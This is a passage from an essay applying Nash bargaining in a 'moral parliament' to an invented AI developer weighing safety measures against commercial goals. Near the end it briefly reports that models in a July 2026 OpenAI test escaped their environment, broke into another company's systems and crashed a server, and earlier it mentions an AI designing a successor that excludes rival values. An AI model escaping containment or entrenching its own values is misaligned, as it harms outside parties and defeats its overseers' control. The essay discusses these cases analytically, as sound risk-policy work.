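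Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also arises when decisions require unanimity. It can't arise between the developer's two delegates, because there is no third party to harm. But suppose the leaders move 10 points of credence from the commercial theory to one on which the company should give generously to charity, and the non-endangerment delegate also favours giving. The generous option would start with 30 votes. If the non-endangerment delegate then traded its 20 votes to the commercial delegate, the option's chance would fall by two thirds, even though the new theory had agreed to nothing. Unlike private trades between pairs of delegates, a Nash bargain among all three would prevent this, since no theory can end up below its disagreement point.

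Riker and Brams also suspected that trading might never settle down, because each exchange changes the expected results and gives others a reason to trade. Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, describe a proof that it does if people trade in pairs. In their model, a committee with an odd number of members votes on several independent proposals by majority rule. Members exchange votes as if they were physical ballots, so nobody can break a promise. A pair trades only if the exchange makes both members better off immediately, and exchanges no more votes than necessary. Whatever order the trades come in, the committee reaches a stable allocation of votes after finitely many steps, where no pair can gain from another trade.

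A stable allocation of votes isn't necessarily a good one. For example, an allocation that gives one person enough votes to decide everything is stable, because nobody can offer that person anything. In related work, Casella and Palfrey show that vote trading is guaranteed to improve welfare only under specific conditions.

They tested the theory in the laboratory with committees of five people, two or three proposals and three different sets of preferences. In every set, at least two thirds of the final allocations were stable. Whenever the theory predicted that a member would end up as a net buyer or seller of votes on a proposal, the data matched the prediction. The individual trades fitted the theory less well. Many of them moved votes towards proposals that the buyer cared about without changing any result. The participants seem to have been building up a reserve of votes, although they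 didn't plan far enough ahead to fit a model of fully farsighted trading.

A vote that doesn't change the result has no immediate value under majority rule, but it does under proportional chances voting, so the participants' habit of collecting votes on their favourite issues would be exactly right for the non-endangerment delegate. The proof of stability is harder to carry over, because it concerns majority rule, under which the 80 commercial delegates would have no reason to trade. The participants' short-sightedness doesn't matter much for the delegates themselves, who are as farsighted as we make them. But somebody has to work out what the delegates would agree to, and people who struggle to plan trades over three proposals may also struggle to predict an imaginary negotiation over thirty.

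Trading votes for money has produced worse results. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a group whose members can buy and sell votes before deciding a single yes-or-no question. In the model's equilibrium, any trade leaves one person with enough votes to dictate the result, and the group can do worse than it would by voting without trade. A lexical delegate with plenty of money would probably become that person on safety. In a moral parliament, however, it can offer only its votes on other issues, and its credence limits how many of those it has.

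The closest match to the running case is a study by Casella, Palfrey and Turban of two opposed groups whose members can trade votes for money. In theory, the minority wins too rarely, given how strongly its members feel, when the two group leaders arrange the trades, and too often when individuals trade anonymously in a market. Experiments supported both predictions. Trading between leaders was still better than no trading, which is mildly encouraging for a parliament with two delegates. But the standard for how often the minority should win depends on measuring everyone's strength of feeling in money, and moral theories have no such common unit.

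People can also concentrate their influence without trading votes. With storable votes, which Casella and colleagues (2006) tested in a laboratory experiment, each committee member gets a stock of votes to spend over a series of decisions.

Storable votes would help a lexical delegate little if the other side anticipated its strategy, which is easy to predict. Suppose there are ten decisions, only one of which concerns safety, and each delegate gets ten votes. The non-endangerment minority could put all 200 of its votes on safety. If the commercial side spread its 800 votes evenly, it would have 80 on safety, and the minority would have a 71% chance of winning under proportional chances voting. But the commercial side could instead cast one vote on each of the other nine decisions and put the remaining 791 on safety. The minority's chance would then fall back to 20%, and it would also lose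 the other nine decisions. Under a contract, it would at least get something in return for giving those up.

### Which decisions to take together

The formula for trading votes compares safety with all the secondary issues on the agenda, so the choice of issues partly determines how safe the company will be. If the leaders consider safety together with an office move and a few other matters, and b/a is 0.5, the non-endangerment delegate can gain at most 10 more votes on safety. Adding the year's pricing decisions might raise the ratio to 5, which is enough to gain all 80. An executive who opposed the safety measures could therefore have the parliament vote on them alone, while one who favoured them could delay the vote until the pricing decisions were ready.

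Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a numerical example of a similar problem, in which Jenny must make one decision about killing and another about a donation. She has equal credence in two theories, which score the four combinations as follows:

| Jenny's plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
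| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the Nash formula requires her to toss a coin for each, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she takes them together, with each theory's worst efficient result of −10 as the disagreement point, letting two die and reducing extinction risk gives both theories a gain of 19. Either theory's top-ranked plan would give that theory a gain of 20 and the other none, so the product of the gains would be zero. Jenny therefore lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories, compared with an average of 0 when she decides separately.

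Newberry and Ord see the same difficulty in parliaments that vote. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the delegates. An agent who takes decisions one by one can therefore make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have made. The problem shrinks as she combines more decisions, but it disappears only if the delegates bargain over her entire life at once, which nobody could work out. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions where it intuitively makes sense, those with serious moral stakes and reasonably clear options.

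That advice is sensible, but it leaves the executive free to choose the agenda. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead propose decisionism, the principle that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. Unless she is about to die, she can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to consider one.

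Decisionism deals well with the executive who separates the safety vote from the pricing vote. If the board could settle both at the same meeting, they belong in one bargain, even if the agenda lists them separately. Decisionism is less clear about where the bargain should end. A board can't plan every price for the next ten years, but it can adopt a one-sentence policy, such as "let the commercial delegate decide all prices for ten years, and adopt every safety measure". If that counts as a plan it can decide on now, the bargain becomes very large again. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what counts as being able to decide on something.

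The principle also makes what an agent should do depend on how well it plans. If two companies had the same credences and faced the same decisions, the one with better forecasters could include more secondary issues in the bargain and would have to adopt more safety measures. A better planner can find more compromises, so this result isn't absurd, but it is odd that hiring forecasters should increase what a company owes the public. This leaves open how a real firm's decisions divide into separate issues.

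### Deals about future decisions

If an agent can't settle everything at once, her delegates might still make promises about later decisions. Lloyd gives an example in which the delegates of two theories with equal credence share a budget of 100 units now and another 100 later. One delegate cares most about what the agent can buy now, and the other about what she can buy later. If each delegate spends half of each budget on their own priorities, both get a score of 750. If the first delegate controls all of the first budget and the second controls all of the second, both get 1,100, so they sign a contract to do that.

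The developer's delegates could do the same if this year's decisions were all secondary and next year's included a release. The non-endangerment delegate would give up its votes now in return for votes on safety later. The delegates can also agree to a promise that applies only if a release comes up. Suppose the probability of this is q. The commercial delegate gains pb for certain and expects to lose q(1 − p)a, so it will promise full safety if b/a is at least q(1 − p)/p. At 20% credence and a 20% chance of a release, the required ratio falls from 4 to 0.8, so the non-endangerment delegate can secure the promise with smaller concessions.

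Lloyd doesn't think the agent should always honour such contracts, arguing that "the dead hand of her past evidence" shouldn't govern what she does. In another of his examples, there is a 20% chance that a second budget will arrive, and the other theory's way of spending it would be terrible by one theory's standards. That theory gives up its half of the first budget in exchange for control of about 75% of the second. If the money does arrive, Lloyd says the agent should do what the theories would have agreed to if they had known it was coming. That theory would then control only about 55%, because giving up the same amount secures less protection against a certain event than against an unlikely one.

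This hurts a delegate that trades votes for insurance. Suppose b/a is 2, and the non-endangerment delegate gives up every secondary issue this year in return for full safety if there is a release. If the company then decides to plan one, Lloyd's view requires the delegates to rework the deal as if the release had been certain from the start. Under those terms, the delegate gets only 40 votes on safety for its secondary votes. The safety share falls from 1 to at most 0.6, but the delegate can't get its secondary issues back. Lloyd's model also assumes that delegates expect later contracts to be strictly enforced, so they bargain under a false belief, as they do when they think a lottery will decide the vote.

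The leaders' credences can change as well. Lloyd argues that a theory an agent has largely given up shouldn't keep much influence over her merely because of an old contract. She should work out what the delegates would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences. If b/a is 5 and the leaders' credence in non-endangerment drops from 20% to 2% before the release, the delegate can get a safety share of at most 0.12, even if it has spent years making concessions in return for a promise of 1. If the credence instead rose to 40%, the ratio needed for full safety would fall to 1.5.

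This seems right for a person who has changed her mind about morality, since it would be strange to keep making sacrifices for a theory she no longer believes. But it gives each delegate a reason to insist on getting what it wants first. The non-endangerment delegate should prefer to get safety measures now and concede on prices later, rather than the reverse.

### Spending everything too early

In a parliament that starts afresh for each decision, the non-endangerment delegate can't exhaust its influence on the first risk it meets, even though it will give up anything else for a little more safety. It gets 20 votes every time and can't save or borrow any. It can therefore trade only its votes on issues that come up together with safety. If it can also trade away its future votes, it can run out of influence.

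Suppose the secondary issues over the next five years together matter five times as much to the commercial delegate as what it would lose from full safety on one release. On the best possible terms, the non-endangerment delegate can trade its votes on those issues for 100 extra votes on safety. It uses 80 of these on this year's release and secures every safety measure. Next year the company plans a second release. Making it fully safe would be an equal loss to the commercial delegate, but it carries ten times as much avoidable risk. The non-endangerment delegate has only 20 extra votes left, which with its own 20 make 40. If the first release has 1 unit of avoidable risk and the second has 10, the delegate removes an expected 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units. If it had used 80 extra votes on the second release and 20 on the first, it would have removed an expected 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 units.

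A lexical delegate that saw the second release coming wouldn't make this mistake. Putting safety above everything else gives it no reason to prefer safety this year to safety next year, so it would save its votes for the larger risk. If it thought the second release had only a 10% chance, it could get a conditional promise of 80 votes in exchange for 8. With the 80 for this year's release, it would need 88 votes in total, which it has. The danger is a decision that nobody anticipated when the delegates wrote their contracts.

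Lloyd's rule would protect the non-endangerment delegate in that case, possibly too generously. If the delegates had always known about the second release, the non-endangerment delegate would have kept 80 of its extra votes for it, so under the rule the company should now make that release fully safe. But the company has already made the first release fully safe, so the commercial delegate has in effect supplied 160 votes in return for concessions worth 100. Reworking old deals in light of new evidence can thus favour either side, depending on which past actions can't be undone.

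The commercial delegates might also try to end the bargaining permanently. Two workshops reported in the LessWrong discussion considered an AI that follows several value systems by something like a vote and is designing its successor. A majority could vote for a successor that leaves out the other value systems, and the participants couldn't find a voting rule that reliably prevented this. Another contributor replied that if the delegates expected a lottery, they would have a reason to agree in advance never to propose such an exclusion, although some might refuse in the hope of excluding their opponents first.

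In the running case, both sides should sign that agreement. If each tried to exclude the other and a lottery decided who succeeded, they would return to the random dictator point, which is worse for both than the Nash bargain. This holds only while the commercial delegate believes that a lottery would decide. If it knew that the larger side always wins, it could exclude the other 20 delegates at once and lose nothing.

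## Whether the delegate wins more than its credence warrants

In the invented example, a theory with 20% credence gets 40% of the attainable safety when the delegates bargain from the random dictator point, and the commercial delegate gives up only 0.4 of its 6 units, or about 7%, in return. The theory seems to get twice its due if we measure the safety it gains, but only a third of its due if we measure what the commercial delegate gives up. To judge whether it wins too much, we have to decide which quantity should be proportional to its credence.

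### What should be proportional to credence?

At least three things could be.

| Measure | Non-endangerment delegate (20% credence) | Commercial delegate (80% credence) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its own ideal result | 40% | 93% |
| Share of the commercial delegate's 6 units | 7% | 93% |
| Share of the gain from making a deal | 20% | 80% |

The last row compares the deal with the random draw that would follow if bargaining broke down. The commercial delegate gains 0.8 units from the deal and loses 0.2 to the extra safety. In the running case, the credence-weighted Nash formula divides the gain in proportion to credence unless the company reaches full safety first.

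An investor might complain about paying for a moral view that the company's leaders think is probably false. This complaint is about cost, so the second row is the relevant one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the name Proportionality for the view that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. By that standard, the non-endangerment theory is entitled to 1.2 of the 6 units. The safety measures it gets cost a third of that, so the investor has no grounds for saying that it receives more than its share of the company's resources.

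Someone worried about fanaticism objects instead that an improbable theory has too much control over a particular decision. The safety share measures that control, and 40% is more than the delegate's 20% credence. But anyone who uses this measure should apply it to the other decisions too. The non-endangerment delegate controls none of the secondary issues, although its credence would entitle it to a fifth of them.

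Kaczmarek and colleagues give a reason to accept this uneven pattern. They find it attractive for Jane to split her donation in proportion to her credences, partly because both her theories regard the donation as one of the most important decisions she will face. When an agent faces several choices, it seems appropriate to them to give priority in each choice to the theories that regard it as more important than the other choices. One of the developer's delegates cares only about safety, except when breaking ties, while the other gives safety a sixth of its total weight.

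Proportionality is a rough standard. Lloyd admits that people often split resources for bad reasons. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds do the reverse. Lloyd says his own intuition in favour of splitting money between moral theories holds up much better on reflection. Even so, a safety share of 40% isn't excessive merely because it differs from 20%. It would be more worrying if the delegate had gained the extra share by being unreasonable.

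### What a more flexible delegate would get

To test this, we can replace the lexical delegate with a balancing one that has the same credence. Suppose it values full safety w times as much as winning all the secondary issues, so its utility is ws + t. It will give up some safety if it gains enough on the secondary issues in return.

When w is 2, the best possible result is worth 3 to this delegate, and the random draw gives it an expected 0.6. An agreement that leaves it no secondary issues must therefore have a safety share of at least 0.3 to match the draw. The lexical delegate would accept anything above 0.2. The commercial delegate's limit is still 1.2, so the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.3) = 0.48. In general,

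s = p + p²(b/a) + p(1 − p)/w,

provided that the result is no more than 1 and that w is greater than a/b, so that safety is still the better thing for the delegate to buy. The first two terms are the lexical delegate's share. The last is compensation for giving up secondary issues that the balancing delegate would have been sorry to lose.

| Value of full safety relative to all secondary issues (w) | Safety share | Share of the delegate's own ideal result |
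|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Lexical | 0.40 | 40% |

Oddly, the company becomes safer as the delegate cares less about safety. The commercial delegate badly wants the secondary issues, and safety is the easiest thing for it to concede in return, so a delegate that is reluctant to give up those issues receives more safety in exchange. Anyone who thinks the lexical delegate gets too much safety should therefore be even more troubled by the results for delegates that are willing to compromise.

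The last column shows the opposite trend, because a delegate with few wants is easier to satisfy. If w were 0.2, the delegate would weigh safety against the secondary issues as the commercial delegate does, so no trade could benefit both and it would get 20% of its ideal result. Its share rises as the two delegates' priorities diverge. At w = 100, the delegate would still give up safety for a large enough gain on the secondary issues, yet it gets a safety share of 0.4016, almost the same as the lexical delegate's. The gain comes from the two sides caring most about different things, as in any ordinary trade, and an absolute refusal to give up safety adds almost nothing to it.

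### Caution as a handicap

A delegate's attitude to risk also affects what it wins. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates a theorem that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. If one of two people is more averse to every kind of risk, then under the Nash solution the same opponent does better bargaining with that person than with the other. Lloyd's donor is an example with moral theories in place of people, because the donor's 60% theory ended up with half of the money as a result of being risk-averse.

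Fear of a random draw is only part of the explanation. If the donor removed that fear by using each side's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the cautious theory would get about 43% of the money. Its utility is the square root of its share, so it gains a lot from the first pounds and little from the last. The Nash formula depends on the percentage by which another pound would increase each side's gain, and that percentage is small for the cautious theory.

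The lexical delegate in the running case avoids this handicap because it compares lotteries by their expected safety share. But someone who believes in the duty not to endanger people might well prefer half of the attainable safety for certain to an even chance of all of it. Suppose the delegate still puts safety first but has utility √s. It then values the random draw only as much as a certain safety share of 0.04. Because the delegate is more averse to the risk of leaving the public with no protection, the formula gives it 0.22 instead of 0.40, and the public gets less protection.

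Lloyd sees no reason why the right action should depend on a theory's risk aversion in this way. He also points out that a utility function built from choices between lotteries doesn't have to measure how much better one outcome is than another. A theory could count every pound given to global health as equally valuable and still be risk-averse about the money. The Nash formula treats such a theory the same as one that counts the later pounds as less valuable.

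*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that caution can help a party when an agreement is itself a gamble that might leave someone worse off than a breakdown would. A cautious party needs better terms before it will accept such a gamble. Suppose that without a deal the company would certainly carry out a fifth of the attainable risk reduction and the commercial delegate would get 4.8, but that any deal has to be a lottery between full safety and none. The delegate with utility √s would refuse any chance of full safety below 45%, and the formula would give it a chance of about 60%, compared with 40% for a risk-neutral delegate.

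If a breakdown in bargaining also led to a lottery between full safety and none, both delegates would get a 40% chance, because each would be comparing gambles over the same two outcomes. The cautious delegate's prospects can therefore be 22%, 40% or 60%, depending on which options the company can divide and which it must leave to chance.

Rausser and Simon argue that even the original theorem is fragile, because it requires one bargainer to be more averse to all risks, including those that might end in a breakdown. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is more averse to every gamble except those that might end in a breakdown or something about as bad, yet who does better against every opponent. The outcome of Nash bargaining depends on the bargainers' attitudes to bad outcomes. Their model has a fixed breakdown that is the worst result for both sides, so it doesn't cover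 the random dictator point directly. But it suggests that we can't predict how a moral theory's delegate will fare just from knowing that the theory is cautious. We would need to know how the theory regards gambles that might leave the public with no protection.

### Could the delegate bluff?

Refusing to compromise can help a negotiator in real negotiations. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses the idea that a negotiator may gain power over an opponent by giving up her own freedom to retreat. If the non-endangerment delegate could bind itself to reject anything short of full safety, the commercial delegate would give in, because it gets 5 units under full safety and only 4.8 if bargaining breaks down.

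But a lexical ranking is not a commitment of this kind. The delegate would prefer a safety share of 0.21 to the random draw, and everyone knows it. Committing could also lower the expected safety share, which would make it a mistake even for a delegate that cared only about safety. If the ratio b/a were 2, full safety would leave the commercial delegate with 2 units, compared with 2.4 from the draw, so the commercial delegate would refuse. The expected safety share would then be 0.20, compared with 0.28 under the Nash formula.

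Uncertainty about an opponent can make bluffing worthwhile. In Abreu and Gul's model (*Bargaining and Reputation*, 2000), each party might be an obstinate type who always makes the same demand and accepts nothing less. This gives flexible parties a reason to imitate obstinate ones. The imitation causes delay, which wastes part of what they are bargaining over, though Abreu and Gul prove that the waste disappears as the probability of obstinate types falls to zero. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (*Bargaining and Reputation*, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment. As the theory predicts, participants imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced.

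This can't happen in a moral parliament if the leaders specify each delegate's preferences and let both sides see them. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise describe Nash's axioms as conditions on good-faith bargaining. If the leaders don't know whether a theory is lexical or merely demanding, they can divide its credence between the two versions and give each a delegate, so nobody has to guess a delegate's type.

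Abreu and Gul's model also shows that bargaining power matches credence poorly. When there are many possible obstinate types, all very improbable, the parties' payoffs are inversely proportional to their impatience. To give the non-endangerment delegate 20% of the gain from a deal, we would have to assume it is four times as impatient as the commercial delegate. But impatience isn't a property of moral theories, and it would be strange to assign more of it to the less probable ones.

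The people who write down the delegates' preferences can still misstate them to get a better deal. Safety staff would do best to make their delegate look less single-minded. If they said it valued full safety only twice as much as the secondary issues, it would get 0.48, and if they said it cared more about the secondary issues than about safety, it could get 0.72. Commercial staff would have the opposite incentive. By claiming that full safety would hurt their delegate as much as losing every secondary issue, they could reduce b/a from 5 to 1 and the safety share from 0.40 to 0.24. Each side gains by exaggerating how much it values what it will give up. The leaders should therefore take the preferences from the moral theories themselves, not from staff who want a particular result.

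Human negotiators who hold something sacred may also behave differently from the lexical delegate. People often take an offer of money for a sacred thing as an insult and walk away, whereas the lexical delegate declines the offer and waits for a better one. A believer in the non-endangerment theory might object to the deal that gives the delegate its 40%, on the grounds that the company owes the public its safety and shouldn't demand votes on the charity budget in return. Such a delegate would refuse to trade at all and would be left with the draw's 20%, so it would obtain less safety than a delegate willing to bargain.

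### Taming fanaticism

The results at low credence are reassuring for anyone worried about fanaticism. With b/a still at 5, the formula gives a safety share of 0.0105 at 1% credence and roughly one billionth at a credence of one in a billion. The gain from trading also shrinks as credence falls. It doubles the theory's share at 20% credence but adds only a twentieth at 1%, because a delegate with few votes has little to trade.

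Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is almost certain that she should save a child's life by paying for malaria nets, but who has a tiny credence in a religion on which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, the religion could determine her donation, since on that view a soul is astronomically more valuable than a life. In a bargain, multiplying the value of a soul by ten changes nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion times the number of humans, maximising expected choiceworthiness would lead her to devote nearly all of her time and money to a cause she considers almost certainly worthless. A bargain from the random dictator point would normally give that cause a small part of her resources.

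The drawback of this protection is that the size of a disaster stops mattering. A non-endangerment delegate gets the same safety share whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone, as long as the delegate gives avoiding it top priority and safety requires the same sacrifice from the other side. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the Nash formula does respond to stakes in a limited sense, since a theory can gain influence over a decision if it assigns that decision higher stakes than the others on the agenda. Assigning higher stakes to the whole agenda than rival theories do gives it no extra influence.

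In some cases, people want a small credence to have more than proportional influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism might still be right not to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she has some credence in a rule against killing. If that credence were 1% and she considered the decision alone, bargaining from the random dictator point would give her only a 1% chance of refraining. The same problem arises in the developer's case. Suppose full safety would take only a hundredth of what the commercial delegate cares about. At 1% credence, the non-endangerment delegate would get just 2% of full safety. Many people would want much more protection than that against a 1% chance of committing a terrible wrong, particularly when full safety would sacrifice so little.

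Bargaining therefore curbs fanaticism in this example, but it also suppresses some caution that doesn't seem fanatical. How much this counts against bargaining depends on whether one thinks a very bad possible wrong should weigh more than a moderately bad one at the same credence. The expected-choiceworthiness rule was attractive because it gives the worse wrong more weight.

### Paid for what it hardly wants

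At 20% credence, the opposite complaint is more natural. The non-endangerment delegate gets half of its safety share by giving up a claim to a fifth of the secondary issues, which it hardly values. The commercial delegate has to concede ground on safety in return for that claim, much as someone might have to buy a concert ticket from a person who was going to stay at home.

This describes the trade correctly, but the commercial delegate is doing something similar. The random draw gives it an 80% chance of deciding about safety, which makes up only a sixth of what it cares about, and it trades part of that chance for something it values far more. Both delegates hold claims that matter more to the other side. If we reduced one delegate's claims because it didn't care enough about them, in fairness we should do the same to the other's.

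The objection is harder to answer when the delegate barely cares about the secondary issues. As we saw in choosing the disagreement point, a delegate with the faintest preference about office locations gets a safety share of 0.40, while one with no preference gets 0.20. The duty not to endanger the public doesn't seem to justify that difference. The rule against trading on invented disagreements would help if the leaders also excluded trivial ones. Charitable giving might still count, but office locations probably wouldn't. That would lower b and therefore the safety share.

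### Whose safety is it?

Others will think 40% is far too low. The company's leaders may bargain as they like over its charity budget and prices because these belong to the company, but the lives of people outside it do not, whatever credence the leaders give to any theory.

One of Lloyd's examples illustrates this objection. A transplant surgeon with some credence in both utilitarianism and deontology could murder one patient and use the organs to save five others. If her credence in deontology, which forbids this, is 20%, and the bargain goes as it did for the developer, there is a 60% chance that she kills the patient. Nearly everyone would say that she had no right to bargain with the patient's life.

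The property rights approach might seem to have an answer, since it has to determine what the agent owns before the theories divide it. Lloyd illustrates the market side of his analogy with a woman who knows embarrassing facts about an acquaintance. He supposes that the law doesn't treat the gossip as defamatory, so she begins with a right to share it and may sell her silence. By the same reasoning, if a company has no right to expose the public to catastrophic risk, no delegate should begin with a share of that right. The commercial delegate would have nothing to sell on safety, and the company would have to adopt every safety measure.

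However, the two theories disagree about whether the company has this right. The leaders give 80% credence to a theory that permits some extra risk in return for enough benefit. If they assumed that such risk is impermissible, they would be treating the non-endangerment theory as certain. That is the same as deleting the dangerous options before the bargaining begins, and it would require full safety even if the leaders gave the non-endangerment theory only one-in-a-billion credence.

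Much of our horror at the surgeon also comes from her credences. Most people are far more than 20% confident that it would be wrong for her to murder a patient, and they judge her by their own credence. Those who think the developer should do more may likewise be more confident in the duty than the developer's leaders are. With b/a at 5, the formula requires full safety once credence in the duty reaches about 36%, so someone with 40% credence would reject the leaders' conclusion even while accepting the parliament.

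This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone could agree that 20% is a reasonable credence and still deny that the leaders may act on it to other people's detriment. But that is a view about who should decide, which a method for dealing with one's own moral doubts can't settle. The parliament is a way for the leaders to decide how to use whatever discretion they have. A regulator who thinks they should have none over catastrophic risks can set a limit without considering their credences.

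### A rival that also avoids fanaticism

The comparison with expected choiceworthiness becomes closer if that rule measures the stakes differently. The main rival to bargaining that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider is a version of the rule that puts every theory on the same scale before weighting it by credence. It can do this by scoring each theory's best available option 1 and its worst 0, or by equalising the standard deviation of the scores. Either way, a theory can no longer dominate just because the values it assigns are very large.

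With the first kind of scaling, the non-endangerment delegate's score is s, if we again treat it as the limit of an increasingly stubborn balancing delegate. Full safety raises its score by 1 and lowers the commercial delegate's by a sixth. At the developer's credences, the expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, so the company adopts every safety measure. If the credence in non-endangerment were below one seventh, the company would adopt none. A theory with 1% credence would get full safety if the secondary issues mattered more than 98 times as much to the commercial delegate as safety did. Under bargaining from the random dictator point, they would have to matter 9,900 times as much.

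In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one rule of this kind. They thought the two did equally well at ignoring options that every theory considers worse than some alternative, provided one chose the scaling or the disagreement point carefully. They found bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism but weren't sure this was an advantage. One of their two main objections was that bargaining's results depend on which decisions an agent groups together, as Jenny's case showed.

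Their other objection was that bargaining is averse to moral risk in the wrong way. Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains, so the first units of a theory's gain count for more than later ones. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, and a breakdown is worth 0 on both. One plan has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory, while another has 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. If the two scales are comparable, an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness is indifferent between the plans. The Nash products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so bargaining favours the first.

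The formula plays it safe between theories, but it uses only each theory's expected value. The first plan could be a gamble that would end either very well or very badly by both theories' standards, and the formula would rate it as highly as a safe plan with the same expected values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concluded that the ordinary rule handles such cases better. This fault is awkward in a method for deciding about catastrophic risks, although it comes partly from the theories' own utilities. A theory that gave extra weight to avoiding terrible outcomes would already assign the gamble a lower expected value.

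In the article published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt viewed bargaining more favourably than before. They called it an open question whether bargaining or the standard rule is superior. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as saying that bargaining is not obviously better, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The article still contains the objection about grouping decisions and a worry about choosing at random.

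In the developer's case, bargaining has the advantage of responding gradually to changes in credence. If the leaders' credence in non-endangerment rose from 14% to 15%, the scaled version of expected choiceworthiness would move the company from none of the disputed safety measures to all of them, while bargaining would raise the safety share from 0.24 to 0.26. Few people can say whether their credence in a moral theory is 14% or 15%, so it is hard to trust a method that depends so heavily on the difference.

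## Applying the model to an AI developer and checking the result

The ratio b/a has so far been assumed. To use the formula, the developer's leaders would have to work out this ratio from a list of decisions, and the hardest part is telling which decisions have no bearing on catastrophic risk. The company's figures below are again invented.

### Listing and sorting the decisions

The leaders start with the decisions they could settle together this year on which the two delegates disagree. Next they estimate how much the commercial delegate would lose if each decision went against it. Only the relative sizes of the losses matter, so the leaders can ask how long a delay the delegate would accept to get its way on something else. If it loses 5 points from a three-month delay and would accept a delay of almost five months to keep control of prices, then losing that control is a loss of 8 points.

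| Decision | Cost to the commercial delegate | First sorting | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more months of testing before the next major release | 5 | Safety | Safety |
| Waiting period before researchers use a new model | 3 | Safety | Safety |
| Tighter security around the model's weights | 2 | Safety | Safety |
| Division of computing power | 16 | Secondary | Safety |
| Dates of smaller releases | 10 | Secondary | Safety |
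| Research hiring | 8 | Secondary | Safety |
| Prices | 8 | Secondary | Secondary |
| Charity budget | 3 | Secondary | Secondary |
| Advertising | 3 | Secondary | Secondary |
| Offices | 2 | Secondary | Secondary |

The first sorting gives a = 10 and b = 50, so the ratio b/a is 5, as in the running case, and bargaining from the random dictator point gives s = 0.40. But this sorting classes every decision without "safety" in its name as secondary, and three of the largest items are wrongly classed that way.

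The clearest mistake concerns computing power, since a company that uses more of it to improve its models reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what each job on their chips is for and publish the totals. In their example, a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, with 51% going to customers. They think audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The example also shows that the leaders should count only the difference between the two delegates' plans, not the whole computing budget, because chips that serve customers still earn money for investors.

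Hiring raises the same issue, because new researchers can work on making models more capable or on making them safer. Release dates determine how long anyone has to test. The timetable for internal tests can matter too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. These probably looked like ordinary engineering decisions to the people involved.

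Moving the three items gives a = 44 and b = 16. The ratio falls to 0.36 and s to 0.21.

The public isn't worse off as a result, because 0.21 is a share of a much larger set of precautions. The commercial delegate's total concession is s × a, or pa + p²b, which rises from 4 points to 9.4. Under the first sorting, the commercial delegate would have won computing power, smaller releases and hiring outright in return for 4 points of safety measures. If every point gives the same reduction in risk, those measures provide 4/44, or 9%, of the attainable safety. The non-endangerment delegate would have done better with the random draw, which gives it 20%.

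A strict minimiser would keep moving items off the secondary side because they also affect risk. Lower prices attract more users, including some who will misuse the model, and the charity budget could pay for safety research. If nothing is left on the secondary side, b is zero and s equals the credence, 0.20. The delegates have something to trade only if the leaders ignore effects on risk below some cut-off, which the leaders then have to defend.

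### Varying the inputs

The next table gives the safety share from the random dictator point at three credences. The middle column is for leaders who take the three doubtful items off the agenda, which leaves a = 10 and b = 16.

| Credence in non-endangerment | First sorting (b/a = 5) | Doubtful items left out (b/a = 1.6) | After checking (b/a = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
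| 20% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

In the last column, s nearly equals the credence. A frontier developer makes few decisions that matter to investors but don't affect catastrophic risk, so its non-endangerment delegate has little to trade, and bargaining adds almost nothing to the random draw.

The choice of disagreement point also matters less with the corrected ratio, which makes the result easier to trust than the running case, though less exciting. With a ratio of 5, the random dictator point gave 0.40, the marketplace's lottery tickets gave 0.70 and each side's worst outcome gave 1. With the corrected ratio, they give 0.21, 0.24 and 0.27. Doing nothing still gives 0 or 1, depending on whether the company launches by default.

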